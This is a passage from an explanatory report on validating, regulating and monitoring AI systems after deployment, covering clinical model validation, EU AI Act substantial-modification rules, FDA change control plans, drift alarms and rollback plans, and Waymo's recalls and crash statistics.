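In 2020, Futoma and colleagues criticised this emphasis in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care*. They argued that a model can be valuable at one hospital without working everywhere, and that demanding broad generalisation may lead people to discard useful models. Youssef and colleagues went further in 2023, proposing in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and regularly afterwards.

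The best argument for local validation is that a model's results at other hospitals may predict very little about its results at the next one. Epic's sepsis model, for example, did much worse at the University of Michigan than its developer had reported. Suppose a pneumonia model is 92%, 90%, 88%, 84% and 76% accurate at five outside hospitals, each with thousands of patients. The average is 86%. If accuracy varies between hospitals roughly according to a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for a sixth hospital runs from about 67% to 100%. Testing the model on 400 of the sixth hospital's patients would narrow the interval to between 3 and 4 percentage points either side of the measured accuracy.

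There is also a strong case for external validation. A model that was fine-tuned and tested at one hospital may have learned a local shortcut, such as a mark that only the emergency department's scanner leaves on images. It will keep passing local tests until the hospital replaces the scanner, whereas a test elsewhere could reveal the problem immediately. Outside testers also have less reason to want a good result. Small hospitals may also have too few patients to test a model themselves. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 138 patients with the disease, so a hospital that sees five pneumonia cases a week would need more than six months.

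A third position is that no amount of testing can conclusively validate a model. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster and colleagues argued that patients and measurements vary between places and over time, so we should expect a model's performance to vary too. They wanted more and better validation studies to measure how much it varies.

External tests help a hospital choose which model to try and estimate how much its performance is likely to vary, but a local test is better evidence for whether to use that model there. The local test should count for more when a model has been modified for a single hospital, because the modification may have made the model worse elsewhere without harming anyone. If the hospital later shares the model, its performance elsewhere matters again.

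A small hospital could combine both approaches. It could choose a model with good results at several similar hospitals, run it for a few months without showing its answers to doctors, and approve it only after enough local cases have accumulated.

### When EU law treats a modified system as new

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest product requirements on high-risk AI systems. These include systems for certain uses, such as hiring and education, and AI in some regulated products, such as many medical devices. Before selling such a system or putting it into service, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight.

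The European Commission's *Article 3* page of the Act defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or changes the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. Intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use" in the provider's instructions and documentation. Moving an unmodified model to a new group of patients could therefore raise a legal question if its instructions exclude that group.

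A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only its current user will continue to use it. However, changes to a system that keeps learning in use don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. That text predates this year's amendments.

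An organisation that modifies a system can also become legally responsible for it. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a hospital that substantially modifies a vendor's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The vendor must still help, for example by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing. Someone who gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose also becomes its provider, but here the vendor doesn't have to help if it had clearly ruled out such a change.

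It's often unclear which changes are substantial. The think tank CERRE works through examples in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), part of a series that companies including Apple and Microsoft supported or contributed to. In one example, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs, then uses it to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds analysis of applicants' videos. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification if the initial assessment didn't cover them.

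Smaller changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the system for all its jobs, with no new data or functions.
- It retrains the model on the latest year of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provided.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one, and accuracy changes significantly.

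The third change doesn't alter the model's trained weights, but it can affect who gets an interview. A change that is technically simple and easy to undo may therefore still have legal consequences. These depend largely on what the provider anticipated in the first assessment, so a provider that expects to adapt its system has a reason to assess a wider range of changes at the start.

Assessing each system separately can also miss problems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one model to estimate surgical risk and a second to detect patients who deteriorate after surgery. The second model sets its alarm thresholds using the first model's risk estimates. A planned update makes the first model more accurate for elderly patients and probably isn't a substantial modification. But it changes the inputs to the second model, which may then miss deteriorating patients despite being unchanged.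 The hospital should test both models together before accepting the update.

These high-risk rules don't apply yet. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. As of June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

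The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that a type of system lawfully on the market before the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change. A significant design change after that date brings it under the full rules. This could discourage owners from updating an old model even when its environment has changed and an update would make it safer.

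### Modifying a general-purpose model

A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, may also wonder whether it has become the provider of a new model. Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties under the AI Act since August 2025.

The Commission's guidelines from July 2025 use a threshold based on computation. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A common estimate of training computation, in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), is

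$$C\approx6\times\text{weights}\times\text{training tokens}.$$

Suppose the original model has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The calculation is:

- Original training: $6\times(8\times10^9)\times(1.5\times10^{13})=7.2\times10^{23}$ operations.
- Threshold: one third of that, or $2.4\times10^{23}$.
- Fine-tuning all the weights on 100 million tokens: $6\times(8\times10^9)\times10^8=4.8\times10^{18}$.

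The fine-tuning is 50,000 times below the threshold. The company would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross it.

If the company can't find out or estimate the original computation, it uses a fixed threshold instead. The law firm Freshfields' guide *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives this as a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models. For an 8-billion-weight model in the second group, the threshold corresponds to about 700 billion tokens.

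Another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), adds that the threshold applies only to companies further down the supply chain. If the original provider continues to train its own model, it is still the same model under the guidelines. A downstream company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification.

This threshold is a poor guide to whether a modified model is safe, because fine-tuning on a few thousand ordinary examples can weaken a model's refusals while using a tiny fraction of the permitted computation.

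Staying below the threshold also doesn't exempt a company from the rules on high-risk systems. In CERRE's example, a company connects a general-purpose chatbot to a tool that ranks job applicants from their CVs. The company changes only the instructions and the purpose, but becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The position is less clear when personnel staff use an ordinary chatbot to summarise CVs and then rank the applicants themselves.

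### Approving changes in advance in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers seek approval for future changes to a device when they apply to sell it. RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance* reports that Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to allow this in 2022. Current guidance for AI is in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

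A predetermined change control plan has three parts, which FDA slides list as a description of the modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. For a pneumonia model, they might contain the following:

- Description: once a year, the manufacturer retrains the model on new X-rays of adults, taken with the same types of scanner.
- Protocol: it tests the new version on 400 ill and 400 healthy adults whose X-rays it has never used. The model must be right on at least 371 in each group, and doctors must review every case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.
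- Impact assessment: retraining could make the model worse for some patients, so the manufacturer also sets a minimum score for each age group and keeps the old version ready.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. According to StarFish Medical, which designs medical devices, a manufacturer that can't follow the protocol, or wants to make a change the plan doesn't describe, is presumed to need a new application.

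In one FDA example, software monitors patients in intensive care and raises an alarm when they show early signs of instability. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model on additional data from real use and to release the retrained model if it passes the agreed tests.

If the manufacturer of a monitor for adults wants to sell it for newborns, that change would normally fall outside a plan. The law firm WSGR, describing the FDA's 2024 draft guidance for medical devices in general, gives a new patient population as an example of a change unsuitable for a plan. The manufacturer would need to test the monitor on newborns and submit a new application, even if it could adapt the model quickly. These plans are therefore much better suited to updating a model in its existing environment than to moving it to a new one.

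## Watching the system in use, with driverless cars as the case

Conditions keep changing after a team approves a system, so the team needs a way to notice when the system stops meeting its requirement and a plan for responding.

### What a team can watch

| What to watch | Needs labels? | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | No | Paler X-rays from a new scanner | A new definition of pneumonia |
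| Outputs | No | A sudden rise in positive results | New errors that cancel out |
| Confidence | No | Many unfamiliar images | Confident mistakes |
| Accuracy on a random sample | Yes | Any common kind of error, including concept shift | Failures too rare for the sample |
| Complaints, corrections and incidents | People supply some | Rare but conspicuous failures | Errors that nobody notices or reports |

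Label-free accuracy estimates can supplement the first three rows, but they failed badly on some medical data, so the team still needs regular labels.

A decline in accuracy takes longer to detect with small samples. Suppose a model is normally wrong on 5% of cases, and radiologists check 100 random cases a week. An alarm set at three standard errors above 5% goes off at 12 or more mistakes. If the true error rate doubles to 10%, the alarm goes off in only about 30% of weeks. If the team pools four weeks of cases, the threshold becomes 34 mistakes in 400, and the chance of detecting the change rises to about 86%.

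### How a drift alarm works

A drift alarm compares recent data with data from a period when the system worked well:

1. Choose a quantity, such as the share of X-rays on which the model finds pneumonia, and measure its normal value $a_0$.
2. Measure the same quantity, $a$, over the latest $n$ cases.
3. Raise the alarm if the difference is larger than chance would easily explain:

$$|a-a_0|>3\sqrt{\frac{a_0(1-a_0)}{n}}$$

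If the normal share is 10% and the hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a week, the alarm goes off when the share falls below about 7.2% or rises above about 12.8%.

Many alarms turn out to be harmless. Even if nothing changes, a team that watches 50 such quantities every week can expect about seven false alarms a year. With a limit of two standard errors instead of three, it can expect more than a hundred. In a system that handles 100,000 X-rays a week, a rise from 10% to 10.5% will almost always set off the alarm, although it may make no practical difference. A harmless change to the images, such as a new logo in the corner of each one, can also set it off.

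Other changes, such as concept shift, can do harm without raising an alarm, and a failure in one case out of 10,000 barely changes any average. A team should therefore label some cases even when there has been no alarm, and use alarms to decide when to label more.

### What a rollback plan contains

A rollback returns a system to an earlier version. It is quick only if the team has prepared for it, and a written plan should include:

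- a complete copy of the earlier version, with its weights, thresholds, instructions and any maps or documents it uses
- the results that will trigger a rollback, and the name of someone with the authority to order it at night or on a weekend
- a release in stages, so that a fault reaches only part of the service at first
- a way to find and recheck the cases that the faulty version has already handled
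- a fallback for when the earlier version has the same fault, such as excluding some cases or stopping the service

A system that updates itself in use also needs a copy saved before each update. The team should practise rolling back any system, because other software may no longer work with the old version.

### Operating scope and winter weather

Engineers call the conditions a driverless car is designed to drive in its operational design domain. These can include a mapped area, types of road, speeds, times of day and weather. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, classifies its cars as Level 4 on the driving automation scale set by the engineering body SAE. A Level 4 car does all the driving itself, but only within its operational design domain.

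In Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), the company describes four steps for adding snow and ice to its scope:

1. Understand the conditions. Waymo distinguishes light snow, whiteouts, icy patches and snowbanks, and has driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy places such as Michigan's Upper Peninsula.
2. Design one system for all cities. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface, and changes the car's speed and braking to suit. Heaters and an automated cleaning system keep the sensors clear.
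3. Test it on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. The simulations include rare events such as the exceptional snowfall in New Orleans in early 2025.
4. Expand the service gradually, with rules for when cars may operate in local conditions.

The steps are sensible, but the post contains no pass marks or failure rates. The snow driving alone can't provide much evidence about crashes. After 50,000 miles without a crash, a statistician could conclude with 95% confidence only that the cars crash less than once in about 17,000 miles. Human drivers in the United States have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), or one in roughly 480,000 miles. Simulation and closed courses therefore have to provide most of the evidence, and their value depends on how closely they resemble real winters.

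Waymo has expanded quickly. On 2 September 2026, it began opening its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 US cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. TTNews, a transport news site, reports that this happened in San Antonio. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) says the company had opened its service there earlier that year.

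In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo told the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), about a defect that meant a car on faster roads might slow but not stop when it detected such water. The perception software had worked, so better cameras would not have prevented the incident.

Waymo narrowed the operating scope the same day by changing its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Four days later, its safety board decided on a recall of 3,791 vehicles. Waymo owns all of them and had already applied the restrictions, so no one had to bring a car to a garage.

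This interim remedy works only if Waymo can predict where floods are likely. Waymo told NHTSA that it was still developing a final remedy. NHTSA's reply of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), marked the remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report. Waymo does not appear to have filed a final remedy by the end of November.

By then Waymo's cars were having the opposite problem. During a storm on 18 November, one in San Francisco stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Several others caused traffic jams, and Waymo suspended the service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). It agreed to another pause from 23 November, before more heavy rain and unusually high tides (St. Clair,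 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

The April restrictions may have had nothing to do with the blocked lanes, which were on city streets, because the recall concerned faster roads. But any rule for flood water has to balance the risk of blocking traffic by stopping for every puddle against the risk of driving into deep water. Waymo had also driven in San Francisco for years, so a storm can create a new environment in a familiar place.

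### The school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop when a school bus is stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past while children might still have been crossing.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The software had long included a feature that keeps cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. It then sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the school bus, and the older feature, which had not caused this problem before, made the car move on.

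The report gives a timeline, and the other dates come from the federal investigations:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the new release |
| Mid-September | Waymo installs it across most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known incident, which Waymo's monitoring finds |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such incidents and find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
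| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo knew of 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. According to NHTSA, its cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, so there was roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. Waymo found the fault by counting how often its cars passed a school bus with the stop arm out. The fault was too rare for any general measure of driving quality to reveal.

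Waymo began installing the fix 44 days after the first known incident. Returning to the previous release, which did not have the fault, might have been faster, but it would have undone the new release's other improvements. In December, Waymo said that its fixes were sufficient and that it would not grant Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

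### What happened after the fix

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, some of them after the November update.

One of them had a different immediate cause. On 12 January a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and nobody crashed. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it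 published the account in March.

The November update could have worked as intended without preventing this error. A test of the software alone would also have missed it, because the error came from a person whose answers the software relied on.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That alone doesn't show that the fix failed, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months by then, and the period after the fix was much longer. For example, if there were 12 incidents in the first two months and 20 in the next ten, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from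 6 to 2. The agency is keeping the total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the real rates. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

### A gap in coverage and a regression

Both recalls involved cars that kept moving when they should have stopped, but the causes call for different precautions.

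| | Flooded road | School buses |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The scope included a condition that the software handled badly | A modification changed behaviour that had worked |
| Affected software | Versions going back to March 2022 | Releases from 20 August to early November 2025 |
| Would a rollback help? | No, because older versions had the same gap | Probably |
| Test most likely to find it | New scenarios, such as deep water at various speeds | Old scenarios, run on both versions |
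| First response | A narrower scope, on the same day | A software fix, after about six weeks |

Adding cities mainly increases the risk that cars will meet situations the system isn't prepared for, because each city has its own weather, roads and driving customs. Updating the software also increases the risk of regressions in every city at once. A company that does both needs to rerun a growing set of old scenarios before each release and look for new ones before each expansion.

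Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes shows how hard it can be to tell whether a problem has been fixed. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs on closed ramps and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips nine days later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

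*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways starting on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the order stands until Waymo demonstrates effective corrections. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide, and at the end of November it recalled 4,488 vehicles before it had a final fix.

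Narrowing a driverless car's operating scope is quick and needs little evidence, but widening it again needs much more, including tests on variants of the failure. For example, software that recognises a closed ramp may still drive between two cones.

### What the crash record shows about a new city

These failures happened in a fleet that appears to crash much less often than human drivers. In the most detailed published comparison, from 2025, Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, examined 56.7 million driverless miles. They sorted crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). An earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles found that the cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes per mile than human drivers, and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury.

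Insurance data support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Insurance claims are useful evidence because they don't depend on police reports.

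These results are evidence about the places and conditions where Waymo drove most of those miles, and much weaker evidence about a city it has just added. By the end of 2025, Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver in its four main metropolitan areas. If it drove another million in a new city and crashed there at three times its usual rate, its overall crash rate would rise by only about 1%.

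It takes a long time for the new city's own crash record to show whether Waymo is safer than human drivers. At the national average, human drivers would have about 2.1 police-reported crashes in a million miles. If Waymo had one, that would be almost no evidence that it was safer, because a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have one or none 38% of the time. After 10 million miles, nine crashes against an expected 21 would be strong evidence, because an equally safe fleet would have nine or fewer only about 0.3% of the time.

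Road deaths are far too rare to measure a driverless fleet's death rate in one city. The United States has about 1.1 to 1.4 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower, a fleet would have to drive about 210 to 270 million miles without a death. At 100,000 miles a week, that would take more than 40 years.

Ignoring the other cities would waste useful evidence, though. Insurers often combine a short local record with a longer one from elsewhere, using a method called credibility weighting:

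$$\text{estimate}=Z\times\text{local rate}+(1-Z)\times\text{rate elsewhere},\qquad Z=\frac{m}{m+K}$$

Here $m$ is the number of local miles, and $K$ is larger when cities tend to have similar rates. Suppose a fleet has one crash per million miles elsewhere, and four crashes in its first 2 million miles in a new city. If $K$ is 6 million miles, $Z$ is 0.25 and the estimate is 1.25 crashes per million miles. If cities differ more and $K$ is only 2 million, the estimate is 1.5. The choice of $K$ matters most when a city is new. A $K$ estimated from four warm cities may be too high for a city with snow.

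Crash rates also leave out most of the failures in the recalls. When a car passed a school bus or entered a closed lane without hitting anything, the incident put people at risk but didn't appear in the crash statistics. An operator entering a new city should therefore count local near misses and traffic violations from the first day, and publish the counts with the number of miles driven there.
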